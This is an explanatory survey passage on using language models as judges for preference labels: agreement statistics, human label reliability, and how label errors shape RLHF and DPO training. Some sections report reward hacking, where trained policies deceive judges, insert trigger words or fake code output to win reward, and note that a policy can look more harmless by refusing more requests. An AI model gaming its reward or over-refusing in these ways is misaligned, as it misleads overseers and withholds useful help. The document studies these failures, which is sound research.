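Some agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa removes it by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Norman and colleagues recommend reporting it as the main figure. Of the judges they tested on MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers with human judgements, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, at only 0.51 despite 85 percent agreement.

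They attribute the gap between 85 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.51 to chance, but chance cannot explain all of it. If the three labels (A, B and tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be a third, and 85 percent agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. The 85 percent excludes pairs that people called ties, while kappa appears to include them. If so, a kappa of 0.51 would correspond to agreement on about 67 percent of all pairs. Much of the judges' apparent success on MT-Bench thus depends on excluding ties.

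Correcting agreement for chance does not recover minority preferences that the labels leave out. In the 80 percent example, if the order of the two answers is random, the judge that always picks the majority answer has a kappa of 0.60 with a random person, higher than the 0.36 between two random people. The correction matters more when one label dominates. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that raw agreement between judges looks high when nearly everything is "safe". Two judges that each called 95 percent of responses safe at random would agree 90.5 percent of the time, with a kappa of zero. But kappa can also be low for good raters. Chen and colleagues' human annotators agreed 97.6 percent of the time on one group of items, nearly all of which had the same correct label, yet a version of kappa for several raters was 0.32. Reporting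 both raw agreement and kappa avoids both mistakes.

A judge can also match human preferences without assessing what the responses say. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors on surface features of both responses in a pair, such as length, punctuation and short runs of characters. The predictors reproduced 67 percent of the human votes in MT-Bench and between 55 and 62 percent of the labels in three other public datasets. One of these, RewardBench, keeps preferred responses no longer than rejected ones to remove the advantage of long answers, so always choosing the shorter response matches the label for 60 percent of its pairs.

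Norman and colleagues' judges scored 79 to 85 percent on MT-Bench, which is about 30 points or more above a coin toss but only 12 to 18 points above a surface predictor. People voting on MT-Bench may really have preferred longer answers, in which case the surface predictor captured part of what they valued. Chen and colleagues could not tell whether they did.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right about 90 percent of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is right only 80 percent of the time, and their unanimity makes the labels look more certain than they are. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore measures the correlation between judges' errors separately from their accuracy. In *Evaluating medical AI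 under missing information* (2026), four judges and several clinicians assessed how AI systems handled cases that lacked needed information. Each judge's acceptance rate was 14 to 32 percentage points higher than that of the stricter independent clinician. The result is exploratory because the study used only 50 items, but averaging the four judges would not have removed any error they shared.

### When either answer would do

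Most preference datasets require labellers to pick a winner, even when they think either response could reasonably count as better. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy and shows that, because of it, the judge model that agrees most often with human labels can be the wrong one to choose.

Suppose that 30 people in 100 clearly prefer response A, 10 clearly prefer response B, and 60 could accept either. If those 60 choose B because it is longer, the human labels favour B by 70 to 30. If a model judge has the same split but chooses A whenever it has no clear preference, its labels favour A by 90 to 10. An agreement test would count the judge as wrong on this pair, although it differs from people only in how it breaks ties.

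Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices, however many are collected, cannot reveal what share of people would accept either verdict unless the options include one for every combination of answers that a rater might find reasonable. For a comparison of two responses, that means adding a third option, "either". The researchers propose letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable and comparing model judges with people on those sets of answers.

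Guerdan and colleagues found that the ranking of judges depended heavily on how they compared the judges with people. On a task about toxic comments, Mistral Small was the best of eight judges when they compared it with all the answers each person found reasonable, but the second worst when they compared it with the single answer each person was forced to choose. Across 11 rating tasks and nine models, the standard method selected judges that performed as much as 31 percent worse than the judges the researchers' own method selected.

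People often choose a neutral option when they have one. In a study by He and colleagues, annotators chose it for 44 percent of the harmlessness pairs and 31 percent of the helpfulness pairs. A dataset without that option would have recorded all of those judgements as preferences.

### Editing the responses

Agreement also doesn't show why a judge chose an answer. In the South African president example, the judge may have chosen based on accuracy, length or caution. Developers can find out by changing these qualities separately. For example, they could make the short answer correct ("Cyril Ramaphosa") and put Zuma's name in the long, cautious one. A judge instructed to prefer accuracy should now choose the short answer. If it still chooses the long one, its original label was right by coincidence.

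Chen and colleagues turn this idea into two measurements. Let $J(x)$ be a judge's verdict on an item $x$, and let $T$ be an edit. Some edits leave the quality being judged unchanged, and others change it enough to change the correct verdict.

$$S = \Pr\big[J(x) = J(Tx)\big] \ \text{over edits that should not matter}$$

$$R = \Pr\big[J(x) \neq J(Tx)\big] \ \text{over edits that should}$$

They call $S$ invariance and $R$ sensitivity. A valid judge needs both, and neither guarantees the other. A judge that always returns the same verdict is perfectly invariant but has no sensitivity, while one that changes its verdict after any edit is perfectly sensitive but has no invariance. Studies of position, length and formatting bias measure only invariance.

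The experiment concerned one quality, whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. A language model made small edits to sentences. Some edits widened a claim's scope, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others strengthened the claim by deleting "may" or adding "substantially". Control edits changed only formatting, formality or clause order.

People decided which edits should change the verdict, because otherwise the study would only have compared one model's opinion with another's. Three annotators reviewed 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence in each pair was the original. The researchers kept an edit only if most annotators agreed that it had the intended effect and annotators were consistent about edits of that type. That left 246 edits that should change the verdict and 96 that should not.

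Chen and colleagues tested 7 judges across 4 domains. They asked each judge for a grade, turned the grades into verdicts with a cut-off, and compared the judges at cut-offs that gave an invariance (the share of harmless edits that left the verdict unchanged) of at least 0.90. At those cut-offs, the average invariance was 0.945, but the average sensitivity (the share of edits that should have changed the verdict and did) was only 0.319.

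The first number is high partly because the researchers required it to be, so the second number is the actual finding. The judges reacted to 32 percent of the changes and only about 5.5 percent of the control edits, which shows that they could detect some of the changes. They noticed wider scope (38 percent) more often than stronger wording (26 percent), and they reacted to the removal of a hedge only 21 percent of the time. A developer who used such a judge to teach a model careful wording would get labels that rarely distinguish "may reduce noise" from "reduces noise".

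Repeatability was a poor guide to which judge was better. In Chen and colleagues' study, Llama 4 Scout gave the same grade 97 percent of the time when it graded an item again, but its sensitivity was 0.09. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its grade only 41 percent of the time and had the highest sensitivity, 0.56. In Norman and colleagues' study, the most repeatable judge also had the strongest position bias.

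The gap may be larger or smaller for other judges and qualities. Most of the seven judges were small or cheap models, and stronger ones might do much better. Chen and colleagues also had to drop the control edits that added length, because their annotators could not agree whether the extra words changed the claim. The figure of 0.945 therefore does not cover length, the feature that worries developers most. A judge may also detect a change but grade on too coarse a scale to show it.

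### Whether human labels record preferences

Most of these tests rely on human labels at some point. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that those labels often do not measure preferences either. They draw on about sixty years of research on surveys and decision-making to describe several ways an answer can mislead.

People answer questions even when they have no opinion, and political scientists call these answers non-attitudes. The classic evidence is Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people who answered the same political question at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers. In PRISM, a dataset of feedback on chatbot responses, one person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

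In other cases people form a preference on the spot, from whatever stands out. Psychologists have found that people who choose A over B may then give B the higher rating. Another PRISM participant rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the rating depended on which came to mind.

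Annotators may also interpret the same criterion differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each may label consistently, so asking the same person twice does not reveal the problem. Pooling their labels combines three different measurements under one name. A judge that interprets "helpful" as "informative" will then disagree with the other two annotators, and the agreement rate does not show that the cause is a word in the instructions.

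It is not clear how common these problems are. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a PRISM participant's ratings of identical content differed by at least 15 points, and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They chose those cases because the ratings differed, so the proportions do not apply to preference data in general. The classification also depends on the researchers' reading of each case.

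People's harm ratings can change when a request is reworded. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, annotators rated pairs of requests that asked for the same thing in different words. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 17 percent of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested the effect of removing inconsistent annotators. They measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, compared with a random selection of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. If the errors had been random, the two halves should have had similar averages. In simulations with panels of five people, removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict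 on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts.

That result is weaker than it first appears. Someone who sees real differences between two privacy requests also counts as inconsistent by this measure. The paper's appendix reports that verdicts flipped for 17 prompts when only the consistent half voted, but also for 11 when only the inconsistent half did. Some of the flips therefore come from changing who votes, regardless of how consistent they are. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering labels this way produces a better reward model.

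Defenders of preference data can reply that people judge clear differences in quality well. When only one of two summaries contains an invented fact, or only one of two programs runs, labellers can choose without first settling what helpfulness means. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that many RLHF comparisons probably meet the conditions for valid measurement, and that choosing between two concrete responses can be easier than answering an abstract question.

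Their data partly support the reply. Ratings of the reworded requests stayed within 15 points of each other in 71 percent of cases, and in 89 percent for a pair that nearly everyone considered harmless. Ratings can also drift while the order of two responses stays the same. A person who scores everything ten points lower on Mondays still produces correct preference labels. Even a choice that varies from day to day can be informative, since someone who picks A three times out of four has a weak preference for it.

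So the objection applies mainly to pairs such as two interchangeable greetings, where there may be no stable human preference probability for a judge to match. The judge will still return a label, probably the same one each time, but that consistency doesn't show that people have a preference. Developers lose little by leaving such pairs out.

Contested questions about values are harder to leave out, because they are often what the training is for. One approach is to have people write down what they want before any judge applies it. OpenAI's experimental CoVal dataset pairs value-sensitive prompts with rubrics written by members of the public, which state what a response to each prompt should do and avoid. A judge using these rubrics applies a written standard instead of predicting what people would choose, and developers can read the rubrics to see where people disagree about values.

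### Checks for a dataset builder

A team that plans to train on a judge's labels could run the following checks before it labels the full dataset.

1. Write down the target. This means naming the population whose choices the labels should predict, or giving the text of the standard they should apply. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, add two questions that teams easily skip: what the chosen criteria miss, and whose values they embed.

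2. Collect human labels on a random sample of the pairs that the judge will label. Several people should see each pair, with "either" and "cannot tell" among the options. If the target is a written standard, the labellers should know that standard and apply it, and not report their own taste. With 400 pairs and agreement near 80 percent, the standard error is about 2 points. The team should then break the results down by kind of prompt and by labeller, because an overall rate can conceal a group that the judge never matches.

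3. Show people some items again. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between and 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, repeating 5 percent of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Rewording a tenth of the items reveals sensitivity to phrasing. To find out whether labellers understand "helpful" in the same way, the team has to interview some of them or compare groups.

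4. Run the judge at least three times on each sampled pair, and in both orders. Norman and colleagues advise teams not to treat a repeatability above 0.95 as good news until they have checked for position bias. They also recommend testing the judge on two benchmarks, one of human preferences and one of objectively correct answers.

5. Compare the judge with a predictor that sees only surface features, and with the level of agreement that people reach among themselves. If the surface predictor does almost as well as people do, the sample cannot show whether the judge assesses anything deeper.

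6. Edit some responses in both directions. For a dataset of medical advice, the team could reformat an answer, which should leave the label alone, and then change a dose to a dangerous one, which should reverse it. People need to confirm that each edit does what the team intended.

7. Publish how each label came about. Chehbouni and colleagues offer 45 questions for this purpose, arranged on five cards. The questions cover the model's version and the date of use, the full prompt, the prompts and models that the team tried and rejected, the way it computed the final score, and the harm that wrong labels could do. Chen and colleagues ask in addition that datasets keep a record of where each label came from, so that others can test whether surface features give it away.

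Few teams will do all of this for every dataset. The sample of human labels and the edited responses deserve priority. The sample shows whether the judge's labels match people's on ordinary pairs, and the edits show whether the judge is responding to the quality the team cares about. A judge that does well on the sample but badly on the edits is probably responding to a feature that usually accompanies quality, and a policy trained on its labels can learn to produce that feature without the quality.

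Chehbouni and colleagues note that comparing a judge's scores with a reference covers only one aspect of validity. The psychologist Samuel Messick argued that an assessment of validity must also consider the consequences of using the scores. For preference labels, the most direct consequence is the fine-tuned model, which a team can evaluate only after training.

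## How errors in the labels reach the trained model

The harm from wrong labels depends on whether the errors are random. If the errors are unrelated to the content of the responses, the policy still learns the right preferences, but more slowly. If they favour a feature such as length, training makes that feature more common, and stronger training can make the policy worse.

### Random errors weaken the signal

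Suppose a share $P$ of correct labels would favour response A over response B, and each label flips at random with probability $e$. A recorded label favours A either because it should and did not flip, or because it should have favoured B and did flip. The share of recorded labels that favour A is therefore

$$P(1-e) + (1-P)e = e + (1-2e)P$$

With $P = 0.8$ and $e = 0.1$, the share of labels that favour A is 0.74. The errors multiply A's lead over an even split by $1-2e$, which reduces it from 30 points to 24. Most labels still favour A as long as $e$ is below one half, and *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) also assumes that it is. At one half the labels are random, and above it most of them favour the wrong response.

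The reward difference that fits these labels falls from 1.39 to 1.05. If the two responses start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 0.5, the trained policy gives A 89 percent of the time instead of 94 percent. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.38 would restore the 94 percent, but no single value of $\beta$ corrects every pair, because flips shrink large reward differences the most. For example, a response that should win 99 percent of the time wins 89 percent of the time after the flips, and its reward advantage falls from 4.6 to 2.1.

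Developers can make up for the weaker signal by collecting more labels. To be equally sure which response most people prefer when $P$ is 0.8, a developer needs about 1.9 times as many labels if 10 percent of them flip, nearly 6 times as many at 25 percent, and nearly 40 times as many at 40 percent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most annotation noise between 5 and 20 percent. Developers who know the rate can adjust the training loss to allow for it.

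In most experiments, random label errors do limited harm. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models trained with 25 percent of their labels randomly corrupted scored 0.804 on RewardBench, close to the result with clean labels. Models trained on entirely random labels scored 0.532, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of training with imperfect automatic rewards. In one, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on a mathematics test with the rewards reversed for 40 percent of the questions, and to 75.9 percent with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent were reversed, whereas the formula predicts only slower learning. Noise can also lower the final result if developers stop training after a fixed number of steps.

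### Systematic bias changes what the policy learns

Let $r$ be the true reward and $b$ the bonus that a biased judge's labels add to responses with some feature, such as length. The reward model then learns $r + b$, and the best policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)\, \exp\!\big(b(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Training multiplies the probability of each response by one factor for quality and another for the feature. A bonus of 1 for the feature multiplies the odds by 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1 and by about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

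Suppose the policy is equally likely to give a concise answer with a true reward of 1 or a padded one with a true reward of 0.5. The judge adds 1 for the padded answer's length, so its labels imply a reward of 1 for the concise answer and 1.5 for the padded one.

| $\beta$ | Share of padded answers | Average reward by the judge's standard | Average true reward | Average true reward if the labels had no bias |
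|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 62% | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 1.37 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Lowering $\beta$ strengthens the optimisation, which brings the policy closer to always giving the better answer if the labels are unbiased, or the worse one with these labels. The judge's reward rises in both cases.

The judge picks the padded answer, which is the wrong one, 62 percent of the time. Collecting more labels makes the estimate of that rate more precise but does not correct the judge's error. The standard error is about 5 points with 100 labels and about half a point with 10,000.

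The order reverses only when the bonus is larger than the difference in quality. If the judge added 0.3 instead of 1, the concise answer would still lead by 0.2, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the policy would give it 88 percent of the time. Biases therefore do the most damage when responses are close in quality. A bonus that both responses receive cancels out.

### A controlled comparison

To compare the two kinds of error directly, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program could check every answer, so the researchers could add errors to the reward and still measure true accuracy. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B, which began at 20.6 percent:

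| Error added to the reward | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% |
| Rejects half of all correct answers, at random | 84.1% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% |

Wrongly rejecting a format did little harm because the model could switch to another. Wrongly accepting responses because they contained a particular word did much more harm. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to begin with it and then usually worked through the sum correctly. But once every response contained the word, they all earned the same reward, so the model had nothing more to learn from. When the word was "python", the model wrote something that looked like code and made up the output.

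The overall error rate did not predict these outcomes. Training could collapse even when the checker made very few errors at the start, because the model learned to trigger them. The outcomes depended more on how often responses contained the trigger before training and whether those responses tended to be correct. A trigger that worked only half the time did little harm, even when it was the word "python".

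Errors tied to length did less harm than errors tied to words. A checker that accepted any answer within a certain range of lengths usually only delayed training, because the model had difficulty producing answers in that range, unless the range was close to its usual length. A judge that simply favours longer answers is probably easier to exploit, because the model only has to keep writing.

Random errors lowered accuracy more for the other model, OLMo3-7B, from 93.5 percent with correct rewards to 80.0 percent when half of its correct answers were rejected at random. The experiment used artificial errors and an arithmetic task, so it shows how different errors can affect training, but not how often real judges make them.

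### Are human labels noisy and model labels biased?

Lambert reports a rule of thumb that human labels have more noise and model labels have more bias. If this holds, which source is more accurate can depend on how many human labels developers collect for each pair. Suppose people are evenly split over a pair, but a model judge always reports 60 percent for A, an error of 10 points. A single human label, read as 0 or 100 percent, is wrong by 50 points. The average of $n$ human labels has a typical error of $50/\sqrt{n}$ points, so it takes 25 labels to match the judge. With 100 human labels the typical error falls to 5 points, but asking the judge more times doesn't reduce its error.

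If each human label costs a dollar, a developer with five dollars to spend on the pair would do better to use the judge, because five human labels would give a typical error of 22 points. But a reward model learns from many pairs. If the judge overrates length, the same bias may affect thousands of its labels, while the random errors in thousands of human labels largely cancel. Low bias therefore becomes more important relative to low noise as the number of labels grows.

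The rule fails when human errors are not random. The crowdworkers in AlpacaFarm, for example, tended to favour longer answers, and hiring more people with the same tendency would not remove the bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that the conditions under which people label can push their choices in a shared direction, and gives an example in which a preference probability moves from 0.50 to 0.53. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the two responses start out equally likely, training on this small shift produces a policy that gives the favoured response 77 percent of the time.

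Human error rates also vary between prompts. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39 percent of the human labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset, are wrong, and notes that disagreement is greater on complex or ambiguous prompts. The estimate depends on the method used to identify wrong labels, since there is no definitive set of correct preferences to check them against.

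Labels can have a low average error rate and still bias the trained model if the errors are concentrated in one kind of pair. Suppose labellers mislabel 60 percent of pairs in which a fluent answer contains an error they would have to look up, and 5 percent of all other pairs. If the first kind makes up a tenth of the data, the average error rate is only 10.5 percent. But on those pairs, a correct answer that should win 80 percent of the time wins only 44 percent of the time, so training teaches the policy to prefer the fluent answer with the error.

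The rule can also be wrong about judges. Some give different grades when they see the same response again, so their labels can be noisy. A judge's consistent bias can also act as noise in training. For example, if the developers put the responses in random order, a judge's preference for the first position only makes the labels noisier. A preference for longer responses does more harm because the policy can make its answers longer but cannot choose where they appear in the judge's prompt.

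### Over-optimisation

In the padded-answer example, training makes the policy worse from the start. More often, the policy improves for a while and then gets worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. This can happen when the most overrated responses are rare at first.

Suppose a policy gives a poor answer 49.5 percent of the time, a good one 49.5 percent, and a strange one 1 percent. The true rewards for these answers are 0, 1 and 0, but the reward model assigns them 0, 1 and 2.

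| $\beta$ | Average reward from the reward model | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| 0.3 | 1.33 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

At first training mostly replaces poor answers with good ones, but later it replaces good answers with strange ones. The reward model's score rises throughout, so developers who watch only that score would not know when to stop. They could also easily miss the problem before training, because a sample of 100 responses from the original policy would contain about one strange answer.

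In the best-known study of this, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of people to supply the labels, and trained other reward models on those labels. They then optimised policies against these imperfect copies. Since the gold model could score any response, they could see when its scores diverged from those of the copies.

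For reinforcement learning, the improvement in the gold score followed a simple formula,

$$R(d) = d\,(a - c \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $a$ and $c$ depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data it learned from. The gold score peaks when $\log d = a/c - 1$. The whole improvement is gone once $d$ is about 2.7 times as large as at the peak.

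For a given distance from the starting policy, the KL penalty raised the imperfect model's score but did not measurably raise the gold score. The penalty can still keep the policy from moving too far, but stopping training earlier does that too.

DPO has the same problem, although it trains no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fitted the results of DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's verdicts replaced the gold score. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

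### Training against language-model judges

Recent experiments show the same pattern with language models as judges. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its scores, then used those judges to train three policies with reinforcement learning.

When judges gave a score without reasoning first, most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them. By the end of training, the gold judge's scores had fallen for every policy. Larger judges delayed this decline and allowed a higher peak, but neither the largest judge, with 14 billion parameters, nor a KL penalty prevented it.

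With judges that reasoned before scoring, the gold judge's scores kept rising, but the policy with the highest scores had learned to deceive the gold judge instead of answering well. The researchers found this by reading the policy's responses. The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred the 8-billion-parameter policy's responses to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 percent of the time on the creative-writing part of a popular benchmark.

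A judge's agreement with the gold judge before training did not predict how well the policies trained with it would score. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, a 14-billion-parameter judge that used written rubrics reached 0.90, and an 8-billion-parameter judge that reasoned reached 0.89. Yet policies trained with the rubric judge scored badly with the gold judge, while those trained with the reasoning judge scored very well. The agreement test used ordinary responses from existing models, not the unusual responses that policies learn to write during training.

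A rising score from a second judge is therefore weak evidence that a policy has improved. Mathematics is a firmer test because the answers can be checked. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small policies on school mathematics problems. Judges scored each solution without seeing the correct answer, and their scores were the only reward.

None of the 12 combinations of policy and judge raised average accuracy on new problems by more than 4 points. For example, a judge with 3 billion parameters accepted 57 percent of the smaller policy's answers before training and 91 percent afterwards, while the share of answers that were correct fell from 33 to 25 percent. A stronger judge accepted one solution in which every step was right except the last, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31.

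Better judges limited the damage. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the acceptance rate rose from 47 to 58 percent while the policy's accuracy stayed at 33 percent. With OLMo-2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter judge, the policy's accuracy fell to 2 percent. Wang also trained both policies with correct rewards. The larger one improved by 5.4 points, so the judges probably held it back. The smaller one showed no clear improvement, so other causes may explain why it didn't progress under the better judges.

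Developers may be able to predict some of these failures. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that the first flaw a policy exploits is usually the one with the highest product of two rates: how often the policy already produces it and how often the judge accepts it.

Over-optimisation can also happen without changing a model's weights. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a program raised a judge's scores by rewriting an agent's prompt so that the agent filled its explanations with terms the judge rewarded. The researchers had also overfitted the judge by adjusting its prompt until it agreed with human labels 80 percent of the time on 15 sets of files. On all 54 sets, it agreed only 51.9 percent of the time.

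### When the judge and the policy are related

The experiments above could reveal errors because they had a gold judge or an answer key. In ordinary development, a second language model often does the checking, and it may make the same errors as the model that wrote the labels. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges made such similar errors that their combined votes were equivalent to about two independent ones.

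The evaluating judge may also be related to the model that produced the training data. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this gives a trained model an unfair advantage. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model, called a "student", on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another on two benchmarks.

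The leakage score measures how much more often each judge chooses its own student than the two judges choose that student on average. Suppose GPT-4o and Gemini each prefer their own student in 60 percent of comparisons between the two students. GPT-4o's student then wins 60 percent of the time under GPT-4o and 40 percent under Gemini, for an average of 50 percent. GPT-4o's 60 percent is 20 percent higher than that average. The same is true of Gemini and its student, so the leakage score is 20 percent.

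With Mistral 7B as the student, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6 percent. It depended on how closely the judge was related to the source of the training data:

| Relation between the judge and the source of the data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Source had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

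The bias did not appear for every pair of judges. The score for GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero, and all the high scores in the main experiment involved Gemini. The main scores did not include human verdicts, so they show that the judges disagreed in a self-serving way but not which judge was closer to human preferences.

Style explained part of the effect. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier identified which student had written each answer with 82 percent accuracy. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their distinctive style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent.

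The students in these tests had imitated whole answers. When students instead learned through DPO from the large models' preference labels, the leakage score was only 5.2 percent. A preference label transmits much less of a model's style than a full answer does, so leakage is a smaller worry when a model supplies only preference labels. But many developers use the same model to write example answers, label preferences and evaluate the result.

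### When a policy labels its own responses

In self-rewarding training, the judge and the policy are the same model. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes the usual procedure. The model writes several responses to each prompt, scores them itself, and learns from the resulting preference pairs through DPO. The improved model then repeats these steps. Training is meant to make the model better at judging responses as well as writing them, so that each round has better labels than the last.

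If its judging does not improve, repetition makes a bias worse. Suppose the bonus $b$ stays the same and each round uses the latest policy as its reference policy. After $T$ rounds the policy is

$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(T\,(r(x,y)+b(x,y))/\beta\big)$$

Ten rounds at $\beta = 1$ therefore have the same effect as one round at $\beta = 0.1$. In the example with the padded answer, average true reward would fall from 0.75 to 0.69 after one round and to 0.50 after ten. The KL penalty limits the change in each round but not the total change, because each round measures the penalty from the policy that the previous round produced.

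*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simple version of self-rewarding training in which a response's reward is the log-probability that the current model gives it. Each round raises the odds between two responses to the power $1 + 1/\beta$. If $\beta = 1$ and there are only two possible answers, a correct answer that starts with a probability of 60 percent rises to 69, 84 and 96 percent over three rounds, while one that starts at 40 percent falls to 31, 16 and 4 percent. The training adds no new information about which answer is correct, so it helps only where the model already tends to be right.

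*CREAM* (2024) reports that for models of about 7 billion parameters, the gains may diminish after several rounds of training, and suggests that this happens because bias accumulates in the model's scores. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) proposes that the preferred and rejected responses become more alike with each round, which leaves DPO less to learn from. Both explanations could be true, and observing that improvement has stalled is not enough to tell which is responsible.

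Self-grading can work much better when the grading criteria come from outside the model. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 4,000 medical conversations, using rubrics written by physicians. The model graded its own answers, so the grader changed as the model trained. Its score on the hardest questions, as graded by GPT-4.1, rose from 0.147 to 0.500. When a fixed copy of the original model did the grading during training, the score rose to 0.446. The self-grading model's agreement with physicians about whether answers met the criteria also held up during training.

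But the answers also became longer, less concise and harder to read. A longer answer has more chances to meet a rubric's criteria, so some of the higher score may reflect length rather than better medical advice.

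## How policies trained on model labels compare with policies trained on human labels

The most direct way to compare human and model labels is to train one policy on each and ask people which policy's responses they prefer. Lee and colleagues did this in 2023 for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, generating helpful dialogue and generating harmless dialogue.

### The same pairs with two sets of labels

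Lee and colleagues used about 92,000 pairs of summaries and more than 40,000 pairs of responses for each kind of dialogue, all of which people had already compared. The largest PaLM 2 model labelled the same pairs. Lee and colleagues then trained a reward model on each set of labels and used it to train a copy of the same small PaLM 2 policy. The baseline was the policy before this training.

For summaries and helpful dialogue, three people ranked each set of responses without ties. For harmless dialogue, they judged each response separately as harmful or harmless, because many responses were equally safe.

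| Result | Model labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful responses preferred to the baseline's | 63% | 64% |
| Responses rated harmless (baseline: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

When people compared the two trained policies directly, they chose the one trained on model labels 50 percent of the time for summaries and 52 percent for helpful dialogue, neither of which differs significantly from an even split. The gaps in the table's first two rows are also too small to be good evidence that either policy is better, because in another evaluation in the paper, a policy trained with the same labelling prompt beat the baseline 67 percent of the time instead of 71.

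The policies tied on summarization and helpful dialogue, even though the reward model trained on human labels predicted people's choices more accurately than the one trained on model labels. On pairs of summaries that neither reward model had seen, their accuracies were 79 and 74 percent, respectively. For helpful dialogue they were 76 and 68 percent. For harmlessness they were 72 and 70 percent, but the policy trained on model labels was clearly more harmless.

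The harmlessness result shows that policies trained on model labels can do better than policies trained on human labels when people judge the responses. But the harmless rate doesn't measure how useful a response is, so a policy can raise it by refusing more requests.

Lee and colleagues used a language model to help choose the final version of each policy, including the one trained on human labels, which makes the policies harder to compare. They picked four candidates with high rewards for each policy, had the model compare the candidates' responses with the baseline's, and read about a dozen examples themselves.

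They also trained a reward model on both sets of summary labels together. The resulting policy beat the baseline 71 percent of the time. The policy trained on human labels alone beat it 74 percent of the time in the same evaluation, but the difference is not significant.

### How much of the gain was length

Summaries averaged 164 characters from the policy trained on model labels, 161 from the policy trained on human labels and 132 from the baseline. To adjust for length, Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the winner from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, then used it to estimate how often each policy would win if the lengths were equal.

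| Comparison | Win rate | Win rate at equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: model labels against baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human labels against baseline | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: model labels against human labels | 50% | 47% |
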